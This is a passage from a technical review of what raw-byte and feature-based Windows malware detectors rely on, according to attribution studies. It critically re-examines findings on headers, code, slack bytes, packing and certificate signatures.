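| Code (.text and CODE) | 3,493 (13.3%) | 2,919 (15.1%) |
| Data (.data and .rdata) | 1,052 (4.0%) | 666 (3.5%) |
| UPX1, which holds packed content | 697 (2.7%) | 596 (3.1%) |
| Everything else, including resources | 5,119 (19.5%) | 3,926 (20.4%) |

In a file like KERNEL32.DLL, the headers end after 1,024 bytes, so they reach into only three blocks. If that is typical, about 60% of the responses the network kept came from two or three blocks per file. Raff and colleagues still saw this as progress, because earlier models built on short byte sequences had drawn almost all their information from the headers of the same data. A weakness of their count is that every block counts once, however much or little its filter moved the score.

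The UPX1 blocks appear on both maps, which Raff and colleagues took as a hint that MalConv had not simply equated packing with malware. This is weak evidence because every other region also appears on both maps in about the same proportions.

The same paper compares MalConv with an earlier network that received only 300 bytes from each file's header. On a public test set, the header-only network reached a balanced accuracy of 90.8%, slightly above MalConv's 88.1%. On files from an antivirus company, meant to represent what real machines hold, it reached 83.7% against MalConv's 89.6%. The headers alone were therefore enough for most verdicts, and the rest of the file helped on the more realistic set.

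### Changing the DOS header

Demetrio and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the public version of MalConv, which has a 1 MB window, using an empty file as the baseline. For one malicious file, they showed which header bytes the method counted towards a malicious verdict and which towards a benign one. The DOS header contained both kinds, although Windows uses only six of its 64 bytes and the others hardly vary between programs.

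They then added up the credit by region. The COFF and optional headers received more than any other part of the file. The .text section also received a lot, which Demetrio and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the chart, suggesting that the file's malicious content probably lies there. Yet their introduction describes MalConv as "almost ignoring the data and text sections". The chart supports only the narrower claim that in this file the headers received more net credit than the code.

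The colours in the DOS header are also weaker evidence than they look, because using an empty file as the baseline can give credit to bytes that all programs share. Demetrio and colleagues therefore added a check that doesn't depend on a baseline. They took 60 malicious files from public collections and changed only DOS-header bytes that Windows ignores, leaving the malicious code intact. MalConv's verdict flipped to benign for 52 of them (87%).

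This is strong evidence that MalConv's score depends on the DOS header, but it doesn't show how much the header contributed to the original verdicts. The new values were chosen to lower the score, and ordinary programs rarely contain anything like them. A part of the input can strongly affect the score at such unusual values even if it has little effect at its usual ones.

Integrated gradients assigns a separate number to each byte, but MalConv's filters are too wide to respond to the DOS header alone. The network's first block usually contains the DOS header, the stub, the Rich header, the COFF header and much of the optional header, and each filter gives one response to the whole block. Changing the DOS header can therefore also change how the network responds to the more informative fields next to it.

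Bose, Barao and Liu published a further analysis of MalConv's mechanisms in 2020. Perasso and colleagues cite it, along with Demetrio and colleagues' work, to support the view that malware detectors use uninformative features, which might make them less robust.

### Three versions of a deeper network

Coull and Gardner trained three versions of their network, BBDNN. The third used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. The table gives the results on test files from June to August 2018, half of them malicious. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught, and its maximum is 1.

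| Version | Training files | Collected | Malware share | F1 | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.27 million | July–November 2016 | 50% | 0.943 | 0.98 |
| Baseline | 15.62 million | July 2015–July 2017 | 20% | 0.919 | 0.96 |
| Baseline with dropout | 15.62 million | July 2015–July 2017 | 20% | 0.869 | 0.87 |

The version with the least data did best. Coull and Gardner suggest that more data and dropout pushed the network away from specific signs of malware and towards features common to both classes. The small and baseline versions also differ in their dates, share of malware and sampling method, so comparing them can't establish this. The last two versions differ only in dropout. Dropout can slow training, but the error on held-out files had stopped falling before training ended, so Coull and Gardner consider it less likely that the third version just needed more time.

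In the embedding layer of the small version, most byte values clustered together, which suggests that the network treated them as largely interchangeable. The outliers included the letters "e", "o" and "t" and the byte that begins a common call instruction. Of the 257 symbols, 13 were outliers in the small version, 31 in the baseline and 158 with dropout.

The first convolutional layer has filters only 11 bytes wide, so it is possible to see what each one responds to. Coull and Gardner collected the 100 strongest responses in each of 4,000 files, then disassembled the six ransomware files to identify the content. Most of the busy filters responded to one of two things:

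- **Pieces of text, mainly the names of imported functions.** One filter in the small version responded to letters found in CryptEncrypt and CryptGenKey, while one in the dropout version responded specifically to the word "Directory", as in CreateDirectoryW.
- **Short runs of instructions.** Several filters responded to series of push instructions, which often pass arguments to a function just before a call.

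The busiest filter in the dropout version did neither. It responded only to runs of the byte 0xFF between sections, which are slack bytes.

A strong response in the first layer need not have much effect on the score, because four more layers follow. To measure the effect on the score itself, Coull and Gardner applied GradientSHAP to the six files, which were loaders, payloads and encryptors from the NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit attacks. The instruction sequences did not appear among the important features at this level. The features that did appear were mostly structural:

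- a checksum of zero;
- the absence of a signature entry in the data directory;
- the import and export tables of a second program embedded in the file;
- the names of several imported functions;
- the Rich header, which counted towards benign.

Coull and Gardner's slides for the paper show how the mix of features differs for one file, the WannaCry worm. In the small version, the labelled features include the zero checksum, the missing directory entries and the embedded program's tables. In the dropout version, they include a .data section more than ten times larger in memory than on disk, and the names of two functions: InternetOpenUrlA, which opens a web address, and CreateServiceA, which installs a Windows service.

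These header results don't have the problem that affects the coloured DOS header, because GradientSHAP uses real programs as baselines. But they come from six malicious files and no benign ones. The labels also involve judgement. GradientSHAP can show that the signature entry's bytes received credit, but the analysts interpreted those bytes as "no signature".

### Why the checksum changed sign

In the small and baseline versions, a checksum of zero counted towards malware. In the dropout version, the credit for the checksum field pointed towards benign. According to Coull and Gardner, this version counted a non-zero checksum, not a zero, as a sign of benign software.

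A detector could reasonably treat the checksum field as evidence of either malicious or benign software. Much malware has an incorrect checksum, while a correct non-zero one usually means that a developer turned on the linker's checksum option. Coull and Gardner attribute the switch between these uses to dropout, which they believe moved the network away from features that specifically indicate malware. The first layer shows a similar shift. Malicious files produced five times as many of its strongest responses in the small and baseline versions as in the dropout version, where 55% came from malicious files and 45% from benign ones.

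But the sign would not reverse just because the network responded to non-zero checksums instead of zero ones. Suppose one network adds 0.2 to the score when the checksum is zero, and another starts 0.2 higher and subtracts 0.2 when it is not. Both give every file the same score. If half of the background files have a zero checksum, SHAP gives a zero checksum +0.1 and a non-zero one −0.1 in both networks. For the sign to reverse on the same file, the checksum's effect must differ between the two versions, perhaps because it depends on other bytes. Otherwise, the negative credit must come from a file with a non-zero checksum. Changing a file's checksum and scoring the file again could have separated these cases, but Coull and Gardner report no such test.

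### The Rich header as a sign of the linker

Coull and Gardner were at first puzzled that the Rich header received credit, because the list of build tools inside it is encrypted. Its bytes look random, so the network should learn little from them. The researchers suggest that the network detects whether the header is present. In their paper, they suggest it does so from a string directly after the header, and in their slides, from fixed bytes around it, such as the word "Rich".

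A Rich header suggests that a file was built with Microsoft's linker. It is more common in clean files than in malware, so it is a mild sign of benign software. In the ransomware files, it wrongly pushed the score toward benign. This explanation fits the data but is a hypothesis, because Coull and Gardner didn't remove the header from a file to see whether the score rose.

They describe their results as standing in "stark contrast" to those for MalConv, though in their slides they say only that the results "partly" contradict them. The checksum, the signature entry and the Rich header are all in the first kilobyte or so of a typical file, where Demetrio and colleagues also found the most credit. But BBDNN's credit fell on fields that experts also choose for engineered features, whereas part of MalConv's fell on DOS-header bytes with no such use. The models' designs may explain this difference.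 An 11-byte filter in BBDNN can respond to a single field, and later layers can combine several such responses, but a MalConv filter has to respond to 500 bytes at once.

### Measuring code and slack

Perasso and colleagues applied the same procedure to both networks, which had been trained on EMBER. They used 210 malicious files (30 from each of seven types, such as ransomware and keyloggers) and 210 benign files from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation.

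For each file, they squared the attributions of all bytes and computed each region's share of the total, then averaged the shares over the files. Malware often lacks a section called .text, so they counted the first executable section as the code. The last column below is 1 minus the sum of their four regions' shares, assuming that the regions don't overlap.

| Network | Files | DOS header | Slack | Code | Overlay | Not measured |
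|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 0.049 | 0.257 | 0.539 | 0 | 0.155 |
| MalConv | Malicious | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.327 |
| BBDNN | Benign | 0.023 | 0.408 | 0.480 | 0 | 0.089 |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 0.027 | 0.112 | 0.553 | 0 | 0.308 |

The code gets about half of the total in every row. Slack bytes are filler that a program normally never uses, yet they get 26% and 41% in benign files, against 9% and 11% in malicious ones.

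Squaring removes the sign of each attribution, so the slack figure doesn't show whether slack makes a file look benign to these networks. The slack in benign files could have pushed their scores up, down or both ways. The difference between the two groups could also come from the files themselves. Perasso and colleagues don't report how many slack bytes each group had, and a file with a larger section alignment has more of them. The benign files also all came with Windows. Raff and colleagues warn about this kind of sample because models trained on it had learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign". Perasso and colleagues used these files only for explanation, not for training, but the slack figure may still describe Microsoft's build process more than benign software in general.

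The table leaves out the COFF header, the optional header and the section table. It also leaves out imports, resources and other data, except where these lie inside the first executable section. In malicious files, these unmeasured parts account for almost a third of the total. The study therefore can't confirm or refute the earlier finding that the COFF and optional headers receive the most credit.

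### Checking the aggregate score

Perasso and colleagues summarise each network with a single score, the average share of the code minus the average shares of the DOS header, slack and overlay. They report 0.2939 for MalConv and 0.2502 for BBDNN. The values in their own table give different results. For MalConv, the average over the two equally large groups is

$$0.5250 - (0.0599 + 0.1739 + 0) = 0.291,$$

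and for BBDNN it is

$$0.5166 - (0.0251 + 0.2600 + 0) = 0.232.$$

The mismatch is 0.003 for MalConv and 0.019 for BBDNN, too much for rounding in the fourth decimal place. MalConv still comes out ahead.

The ranking differs between benign and malicious files. On benign files, MalConv scores 0.233 and BBDNN only 0.049, because slack receives almost as much as code in BBDNN. On malicious files, BBDNN leads by 0.414 to 0.350. A buyer who used the combined score to choose between the networks, as Perasso and colleagues propose, would not see this difference.

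A positive score shows only that code receives more relevance than three selected regions combined, although they also interpret it as showing that most of the relevance goes to the important features. If relevance anywhere outside the code section counted against the network, the scores would fall to 0.05 for MalConv and 0.03 for BBDNN. That would be too harsh, since imports and data can be informative, but the difference between 0.29 and 0.05 shows how much the score depends on the choice of regions.

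### Region length and the missing overlay

Perasso and colleagues acknowledge that the shares are not corrected for length, so code can get half of the total simply by filling a large part of the window. If KERNEL32.DLL had MalConv's average shares for benign files, its code's share would be 11 times that of its DOS header and stub, but the average squared attribution per byte would be about 340 times higher in the header and stub.

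The zeros for the overlay are harder to interpret. Of the 420 files, 283 are longer than BBDNN's 100 KB window and 100 are longer than MalConv's 1 MB window, so any overlay in them would be partly or entirely cut off. (In an earlier version of their paper, Perasso and colleagues wrote that most of the files exceeded 1 MB, which conflicts with the published count.) Truncation could explain much of BBDNN's zero, but it explains MalConv's less well, because 320 of the files fit entirely within MalConv's window. Those files may have had no overlays, or their overlays may never have produced any filter's strongest response.

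Either way, an overlay can affect MalConv's score when a file has one within the window, so the zero doesn't show that the network ignores overlays. Demetrio and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which bytes appended to malware changed the network's verdict.

### Why the results for MalConv differ

Demetrio and colleagues (2019) found that the headers received more credit than the code in MalConv, while Perasso and colleagues (2025) found that the code received far more credit than the DOS header. These results are compatible because the headers with the most credit in the 2019 study were the COFF and optional headers, which the 2025 study didn't measure. The studies roughly agree that the DOS header receives some credit and the code receives a lot.

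The rules for adding up credit also differ, with signed sums in 2019 and sums of squares in 2025. Code has many bytes whose positive and negative credit can cancel out, so a signed sum may make code look less important than a sum of squares does.

| Study | Network | Files explained | What the study added up | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raff and colleagues | MalConv, 2 MB | 224 | Blocks kept by max-pooling | 58–61% of blocks from headers |
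| Demetrio and colleagues | MalConv, 1 MB | One malicious file in the region chart | Signed credit | COFF and optional headers ahead of code |
| Coull and Gardner | BBDNN, three versions | 6, all ransomware | Signed credit of neighbouring bytes | Checksum, signature entry, imports, Rich header |
| Perasso and colleagues | MalConv and BBDNN | 420 | Squared credit | Code about half, slack 9–41% |

The files differ too. The 2019 region chart appears to cover a single malicious program, which may not resemble the average of 210. Both studies used versions of MalConv trained on EMBER, but they took them from different software collections and may not have used the same weights. Coull and Gardner's three versions show that different weights can lead to different explanations.

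Of these four factors, the choice of regions certainly contributed, and the adding rule probably did. How much the files and weights matter is unknown. A researcher could find out by applying both rules to the same files and weights, with the COFF and optional headers included. Until then, the evidence doesn't justify saying that MalConv ignores code or that it mainly relies on it. The safest conclusion is that it responds to both code and headers, and that header bytes influence it far more than their number would suggest.

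### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 test newer designs. Neither computes attributions, but both give indirect evidence about which parts of a file are enough for a verdict.

Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, adapted a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to the first bytes of Windows programs. With 50,000 bytes per file, their MalwareFormer was 98.35% accurate, compared with 95.71% for MalConv on the same input. In a separate comparison, accuracy rose only slightly with longer inputs, from 98.13% with 50,000 bytes to 98.45% with 100,000 and 98.48% with 200,000. This gain of 0.35 points is not much larger than the 0.22-point difference between the two 50,000-byte results.

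The start of the file, which contains all the headers and some of the code, is therefore enough for this model to reach nearly all of its accuracy. The experiment can't show how much of that accuracy depends on the headers and how much on the code that follows them, and it doesn't rule out that a network with a longer window also uses later bytes.

Eljamal and Hendawi also grouped the input files by entropy and compared the model's errors. In the groups with entropy below 7, the model wrongly flagged at most 2.07% of benign files. In the group from 7 to 8, a range typical of packed or compressed content, it wrongly flagged 14.24% of benign files and missed 0.08% of malware. They conclude that the model strongly associates extreme entropy with malware.

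A rough reconstruction from the reported figures suggests that only about 300 of the 5,011 files in the high-entropy group were benign, and that the model flagged about 43 of those. Because high entropy is associated with malware in this dataset, a model that learns the association makes few mistakes overall, and this model's accuracy in the group was 99.06%. But it correctly passed about 86% of the high-entropy benign files, so it can't be using entropy alone. The error rate also doesn't show which bytes led to the false alarms, as packed files differ from others in their section names, imports and headers as well as their entropy.

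Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Bytes*, took the opposite approach and removed the headers. They gave their networks only the executable sections of each program, as bytes, disassembled instructions or decompiled source code. They excluded packed files and kept only one copy of programs with identical code, then trained on 25,000 files and tested on 8,000 later ones. The best network that used only code bytes was 97.3% accurate, compared with 97.0% for a newer variant of MalConv that received the first million bytes of each file, including headers.

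Code is thus enough for accurate detection when the files are not packed. However, the successful network had first learned to predict the next piece of code in about 800,000 programs, and the same design without this pretraining reached only 90.2%. The MalConv variant did much better without pretraining, which might mean that headers and other parts of the file offer easier cues, but the two designs differ in too many ways to be sure.

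Together with Raff and colleagues' header-only network, this result shows that a detector can work fairly well using either the headers or the code alone. If a network receives both, nothing in training favors the part that an analyst would choose. Kurlandski and colleagues limited their networks to code partly to make them less likely to learn cues that malware authors can easily change. They describe explanation methods for such models as an open area of research.

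## What do detectors built on engineered features rely on?

Among the features that SHAP ranks highest for these detectors, most of those with readable names describe how someone built, packed or signed the file, and few describe what the program does when it runs. A detector that uses engineered features should be easier to explain than one that reads raw bytes, because an analyst can read a name such as "number of executable sections" without looking up what lies at a given position in the file. But many of the top-ranked features have names that mean little to an analyst.

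The evidence is also patchy. One SHAP study explains four files, another covers only ransomware, and the largest explains a model that evaluates timestamps rather than malware. The most detailed experiment uses small decision trees instead of SHAP.

### Four files from EMBER

Kumar and Subbiah (2022), in *Zero-Day Malware Detection and Effective Malware Analysis*, trained gradient-boosted trees on EMBER files from January 2017. They represented each file as 2,351 numbers, the original format from *EMBER* (2018). The model was 97.9% accurate on files from February 2017, with 914 false alarms and 362 missed malicious files.

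They then used SHAP to explain one February file for each possible outcome. To make the values easier to read, they multiplied all of a file's SHAP values by the same factor so that the values sum to a difference in probability. Positive values point towards malware.

| File | Leading features | All features outside the top nine |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, flagged | Import slot 321 (−0.18), header-flag slot 1 (+0.16), byte-histogram entry 33 (+0.15) | +0.16 |
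| Malicious, missed | Number of readable and executable sections (+0.28), header-flag slot 1 (+0.15), number of imports (−0.13) | −0.60 |
| Malicious, detected | Header-flag slot 1 (+0.03) | +0.17 |
| Benign, passed | Subsystem slot 9 (−0.33), header-flag slot 1 (+0.08) | −0.23 |

The readable features here concern file structure, but the highest-ranked feature can be a poor guide to the verdict. In the false alarm, it pushed the score towards benign, so it can't explain the alarm. In the missed malicious file, it correctly pointed to malware, but more than 2,000 features with small values outweighed it. In the detected malware, no single feature added more than 0.03 to the score.

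Kumar and Subbiah turned these patterns into rules for spotting the model's mistakes and report that the rules raise accuracy on the February and March files to 100%. They derived each rule from a single file whose true label they already knew. Four files are too few to show that such rules would work on new files.

### Why a top-ranked feature can be unreadable

The original EMBER format hashes the names of imported libraries and functions into 1,280 slots. If the training files import 128,000 different names, each slot holds 100 of them on average, so a high SHAP value for slot 321, for example, doesn't identify which name matters. An analyst who has the file can narrow this down by hashing its imports and noting which fall into that slot. But the model learned its response to the slot from every name that shares it, and perhaps mostly from a function that this file doesn't import.

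The header flags have the same problem on a smaller scale. The COFF header has 15 defined flags, which record, for example, whether the file is a library or whether someone removed its debugging information. The original format hashes them into ten slots, so some flags must share a slot. Slot 1 raised the score of all four files in the table, but we can't tell from the slot number alone which flag was responsible.

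Byte histograms involve no hashing, but they are still hard to interpret. Entry 33 is presumably the share of bytes with the value 32, since the numbering starts at 1 and byte values start at 0. Byte 32 is a space in text but can mean almost anything elsewhere, and the histogram doesn't record where the bytes were. The share can also change when the bytes it counts stay the same. If a 100 KB file has 2,000 of these bytes, appending 100 KB of zeros cuts their share from about 2% to 1%.

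The byte-entropy features combine both kinds of information. For each overlapping stretch of 2,048 bytes, the software measures the entropy and counts the byte values in a grid with 16 levels of entropy and 16 ranges of byte values. The feature "byteentropy_77" is one cell of that grid. If the cells are numbered row by row, with one row per entropy level, cell 77 counts bytes from 208 to 223 in stretches with an entropy between 2 and 2.5. Packed content has far higher entropy, although an analyst who saw "byte entropy" at the top of a list might well think of packing.

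Mohseni and colleagues found that the byte histogram, byte entropy and string features are correlated in EMBER2018 and BODMAS. The feature group that gets the most credit in an explanation may therefore not be the one the model depends on.

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) plans a test on EMBER2024 that accounts for this problem. The test would compare each file's top features with documented malware behaviours. If none of those features has a behavioural meaning, the file would get no score and count as not interpretable.

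### Header fields in ransomware and the trouble with timestamps

*AdaFedXplain* (2026) describes a ransomware detector for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. SHAP gave its highest rankings to header properties for resources, debug information, operating-system compatibility and dynamic linking. Cryptocurrency-related patterns and a low number of sections also helped the model detect ransomware. Only the cryptocurrency patterns have an obvious connection to what ransomware does, since ransom notes often demand payment in Bitcoin. The other features describe the file's structure and how its developer built it.

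The largest analysis of this kind covers 539,869 test files from EMBER2024. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, trained boosted trees to recognise files whose build time in the COFF header is obviously wrong. A timestamp counts as wrong if it meets any of these conditions:

- it is zero;
- it is earlier than 1995, or in 2030 or later;
- it is more than a day later than the file's first appearance on VirusTotal;
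- at least 1,000 files in the dataset have exactly the same one.

By this rule, 48% of the malicious test files and 33% of the benign ones have a wrong timestamp. The model separates files with wrong timestamps from the rest with an ROC AUC of 0.994, although Raff and Kapoor removed the timestamp from its input.

Raff and Kapoor used TreeSHAP to compare each feature's average SHAP value in malicious and benign files. The gap between the signing date and the build date differed most, followed by the size of the debug data, the size of the uninitialized data and the signing date itself. The build date was not in the detector's input, but if a file has a signature, subtracting the gap from the signing date gives it exactly. Raff and Kapoor acknowledge that this indirect evidence remains, and they kept the signature features because they also hold other useful information. Deleting a suspicious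 feature from a detector's input therefore doesn't necessarily remove the information.

The remaining top features include the linker version, the number of Rich header entries and a parser warning about section flags. Raff and Kapoor suspect that these features reflect the tools and build environments behind the files and do not cause timestamps to be wrong. Three of the top 15 are hashed import slots, which Raff and Kapoor could not trace to particular functions. The other 12 have readable names, partly because the newest EMBER format gives individual header flags their own positions.

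This ranking shows how much information about a file's origin the EMBER features contain, and a malware detector can learn to use that information. But the ranking does not describe malware detectors themselves. Raff and Kapoor checked whether the SHAP values for each feature group correlated with the malware scores of the detectors that Joyce and colleagues released. For all but one group, the correlations ranged from negative to positive, depending on the detector and the files.

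Attributions can help attackers as well as analysts. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) demonstrates that attackers can use them to identify features to exploit.

### Six mixes of packed and unpacked files

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, asked whether a detector learns malicious behaviour or only recognises packing. They varied how many of the benign training files were packed and checked whether the detector's leading features changed.

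Their files came from a dataset that Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, compiled. It contains 50,724 programs:

- 33,681 packed malicious files;
- 12,647 packed benign files;
- 4,396 unpacked benign files.

Each file has 56,526 features in nine groups, including header fields, imports, the Rich header, readable strings, short byte sequences (byte n-grams) and short instruction sequences (opcode n-grams). The n-grams and strings keep their original content instead of being hashed, so an analyst can search for them in a file. Mohammed and Zhang removed a few features, including two called "malicious_vt" and "benign_vt" that, judging by their names, would have revealed VirusTotal's verdict.

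Each of the six mixes contains 8,792 files, half of them packed malware and half benign. The share of benign files that are packed rises in steps from 0% in the first mix to 100% in the last.

| Share of benign files that are packed | Unpacked benign | Packed benign | Top feature for TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,396 | 0 | The string "QQSV" in four of five runs |
| 20% | 3,517 | 879 | Certificate bytes |
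| 40% | 2,637 | 1,758 | Certificate bytes in all five runs |
| 60% | 1,758 | 2,637 | Certificate bytes |
| 80% | 879 | 3,517 | Certificate bytes in four of five runs |
| 100% | 0 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |

For each mix, Mohammed and Zhang drew five samples and trained a new TabNet detector on each. TabNet is a neural network for tabular data that selects a subset of the features at each of several steps. Its accuracy exceeded 90% in every run.

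The explanations for each detector come from TRUSTEE, a tool that trains surrogate trees. TRUSTEE repeatedly took a tenth of the data, trained small decision trees to reproduce TabNet's verdicts and selected the trees that matched them best. Each feature in the resulting tree has an importance score, and a tree's scores add up to 1.

In the last, manual step, Mohammed and Zhang located each feature with a score above zero in actual files, examined the surrounding bytes and the section it was in, and counted how many files of each type contained it. Security experts then helped them label each feature as program behaviour or an artifact. They report that 85 to 90% of the important features were artifacts: traces of packing, file metadata or fragments of text.

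### From compiler traces to certificates

When no benign file was packed, the string "QQSV" had an importance of 0.43 to 0.53 in four of the five runs. Its four bytes are machine code rather than text. They encode four push instructions, which save values at the start of a function, and packing hides this sequence. The files that contained it also had a Rich header, so Mohammed and Zhang consider it a trace of Microsoft's compiler.

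In one run, "QQSV" appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign files and in 339 of the 4,396 packed malicious ones. (The paper's text gives at least 3,350 for the benign files, which is probably the total for both groups.) A rule that calls every file with "QQSV" benign and every other file malicious would therefore classify 80% of these files correctly, without any information about what the programs do.

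Once a fifth of the benign files were packed, byte sequences from digital certificates took the top position. One of the most frequent, 01 05 05 07 03 08 in hexadecimal, is the end of the encoded identifier for "time stamping", one of the purposes a certificate can have. Another common sequence encodes a country field with the value "US". Publishers sign files after any packing, so packing doesn't hide the signature.

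In one run of the 40% mix, the time-stamping bytes appeared in 67% of the packed benign files and 61% of the unpacked ones, but in only 4% of the malware, so they were a useful cue for both kinds of benign file. Calling every file with these bytes benign and every other file malicious would be right about 80% of the time, as with the old cue.

Certificate bytes still ranked highest as the share of benign files that were packed rose further. At 80%, the only exception was a run in which the fragment "://www" ranked first. Pieces of text from function names, installer messages and version information ranked below the certificates. This text was in UTF-16, which uses two bytes for most characters. Instruction sequences and names of imported functions also appeared in the lower ranks.

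The mix with only packed files is the most informative about packing. Packing alone can't separate malware from benign software in that mix, yet TabNet still exceeded 90% accuracy. It must have used something else, and the surrogate trees suggest that this was mainly the presence of a signature. A more direct test would have been to remove signatures from files and see whether the verdicts changed, but Mohammed and Zhang didn't do this.

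### A second classifier and a second dataset

Mohammed and Zhang repeated the experiment with XGBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees, and report that it relied on the same kinds of features. Their figures can't support this for the mix without packed benign files, because the top feature and its importance are identical to those for TabNet in all five runs, to the third decimal place. Two such different models are very unlikely to produce the same five numbers, so Mohammed and Zhang probably copied the TabNet results into the XGBoost table by mistake.

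The results for the other mixes differ from TabNet's. With 20% of the benign files packed, the leading features were "QQSV" in one run, time-stamping bytes in two, and the text fragments "oratio" and "Code" in the others. These fragments may come from "Corporation" and "Code Signing", which are common in certificates. With 40% or more packed, a certificate sequence was the leading feature in all 20 runs. This is reasonable evidence that the reliance on certificates comes from the data and not from TabNet's design.

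They also applied the method to XGBoost models trained on EMBER. Here the surrogate trees were extremely simple:

| Run | Features in the tree | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | byteentropy_77 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Import of GetDC from USER32.dll | 1.00 |
| 3 | Number of web addresses among the strings | 0.77 |
| | Byte-histogram entry 131 | 0.23 |

Mohammed and Zhang conclude that the detector depends almost entirely on one feature at a time, but it is more likely that the surrogate trees failed. They state that all their XGBoost models were more than 95% accurate. If the tree in the second run agreed with its model on 95% of files, it would have to be at least 90% accurate using only GetDC, an ordinary function that programs call before drawing on the screen. The feature's full name, "imports_USER32.dll_18=GetDC", even suggests that it only registers GetDC at one position in the import list. It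 is hard to believe that this feature separates nearly all malware from benign software, or that an unrelated one would do so equally well in the next run.

Alternatively, some quirk in how they prepared the EMBER files may have made the two classes trivial to separate. Either way, these three trees are poor evidence about detectors trained on EMBER.

### Problems with the design

None of the six mixes contains unpacked malware, because the source dataset has none. In the mix without packed benign files, all the malware is packed and none of the benign files are. Any training algorithm would learn to use packing there, so the result was almost inevitable. The other mixes weaken the link by adding packed benign files, but all their malware is still packed. Testing whether a detector treats packing itself as malicious would also require checking whether it misses unpacked malware.

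Packing also hides most of the code from which a static detector could learn malicious behaviour, so behavioural features may be scarce because of the choice of files, not because the detector tends to use other features. The code-only networks of Kurlandski and colleagues were accurate on unpacked files, which is consistent with this explanation.

The surrogate trees are another possible source of error, because Mohammed and Zhang don't report how often the trees agreed with the detector. Small trees also exaggerate the role of a few features. Every file is tested at the top of the tree, so the feature used there tends to receive a large share of the total importance. In the TabNet runs with published scores, the top feature scored between 0.43 and 0.62.

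Certificate features add to this effect because they come in sets. A signed file usually contains many of the same sequences, so a tree needs only one of them, and the rest get little or no importance. TabNet might rely on dozens of them, or on many weak features that the tree leaves out. TabNet also selects features as part of its normal operation, so comparing its selections with the trees' would have been a useful check.

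The five runs per mix provide limited confirmation of each other because some use the same files. Mohammed and Zhang aimed for samples with little overlap, but the mix without packed benign files needs all 4,396 unpacked ones. Its benign half is therefore identical in every run, which is why "QQSV" appears in exactly 3,018 benign files each time. The fully packed mix also can't avoid overlap, since five separate samples would need 21,980 packed benign files and the dataset has 12,647. Mohammed and Zhang may have reused files even where separate samples were possible. In the 80% mix, the same instruction sequence appears in exactly 221 unpacked benign files in two runs, which suggests that both used the same 879 files.

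The figure of 85 to 90% also depends on how the authors labelled the features. They count opcode sequences as behaviour because, they say, these reflect the program's code. But they count "QQSV" as a compiler artifact, although it is also a sequence of instructions. They might have labelled it differently if the software had extracted it as an opcode sequence instead of a string. They may also have labelled some features as behaviour that don't reflect what the program does. In the one run where "QQSV" wasn't the top feature, a sequence of "inc" and "add" instructions was, found in 3,408 benign files and 628 malicious ones. This counts as behaviour under the authors' rule, but it may be common in the benign files only because their code isn't packed.

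Mohammed and Zhang list the top three features of each TabNet run for three of the six mixes, 45 entries in total. Opcode sequences make up 13 of these entries (29%) and account for 19% of the listed importance. In the 80% mix, 7 of the 15 entries are opcode sequences, and one of them ranks second in every run. Mohammed and Zhang's percentage covers all features with a score above zero in all the mixes, so it could still be correct, but the published lists show a larger role for code than it suggests. Alharbi and Syed plan to have two people independently assign behaviours to features and to report how often the two agree. Mohammed and Zhang report no such measure, so their percentage is best read as a rough estimate that other analysts might put lower or higher.

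## When is reliance on a header field or on packing a spurious correlation?

A detector that gives weight to a zero checksum or a certificate may be making a mistake or using good evidence. Researchers who think it is a mistake usually call it a spurious correlation. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) uses this term when artifacts unrelated to the security problem separate the classes, so the model adapts to them instead of solving the task. For example, if most attacks in a dataset come from one network region, an intrusion detector may learn that region's IP addresses instead of attack patterns.

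The difficulty is the word "unrelated". In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it comes from chance or from a third variable that influences both variables, according to *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026). Of the 287 machine learning papers on the subject that Bell and Wang examined, only 12 used this causal definition. Far more objected to correlations because they fail on new data (126 papers), are irrelevant to the task (104), do harm (80) or are not what a person would use (53). Some papers gave several reasons.

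### Three properties

Papers on malware detection often run three properties together:

- **No effect on behaviour.** Someone can change the feature and the program still does the same thing.
- **No causal link to malice.** The feature and the label go together only by chance or because of a third factor.
- **Instability.** The link between the feature and the label changes from one dataset to another.

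Malice can cause packing, since a criminal may pack a malicious program to hide it, even though packing a harmless program doesn't make it harmful. The correlation between the two is spurious in the statistical sense only if something else explains it, such as a build kit that happens to be popular with criminals.

A feature can have one of these properties without the others. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, yet the brightness of the night is a fairly good guide to the tide and will remain one. With packing, by contrast, a causal link would disappear if criminals stopped packing their programs because detectors had learned to look for it.

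### Five cues

The table applies the three properties to cues from the explanation studies. The last two columns rest partly on judgement, because nobody has measured all of these links across datasets.

| Cue | Does changing it affect the program? | Likely source of the link | What could change the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero checksum | Only in drivers and some system libraries | Build settings | The share of drivers and system files |
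| Missing signature | Only where Windows demands one | Criminals avoid identifying themselves; signing costs money | The share of unsigned hobby or in-house software |
| Missing Rich header | No | Choice of build tools; deliberate removal | The share of programs from non-Microsoft tools |
| Slack bytes | Normally not | Compiler and alignment | Benign files that all come from one developer |
| High entropy | Packing preserves behaviour | Hiding code; saving space; protecting trade secrets | The share of benign files that are packed |

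Even the first column depends on the kind of file, since a missing signature can stop one program from loading and make no difference to another. Microsoft's *Kernel-mode Driver Validation*, written for Windows Server 2008, requires signatures on all kernel drivers on 64-bit x86 machines, but on only 11 named files on 32-bit machines. Versions of Windows before Vista ignore the header flag that forces a signature check, according to Microsoft's */INTEGRITYCHECK*.

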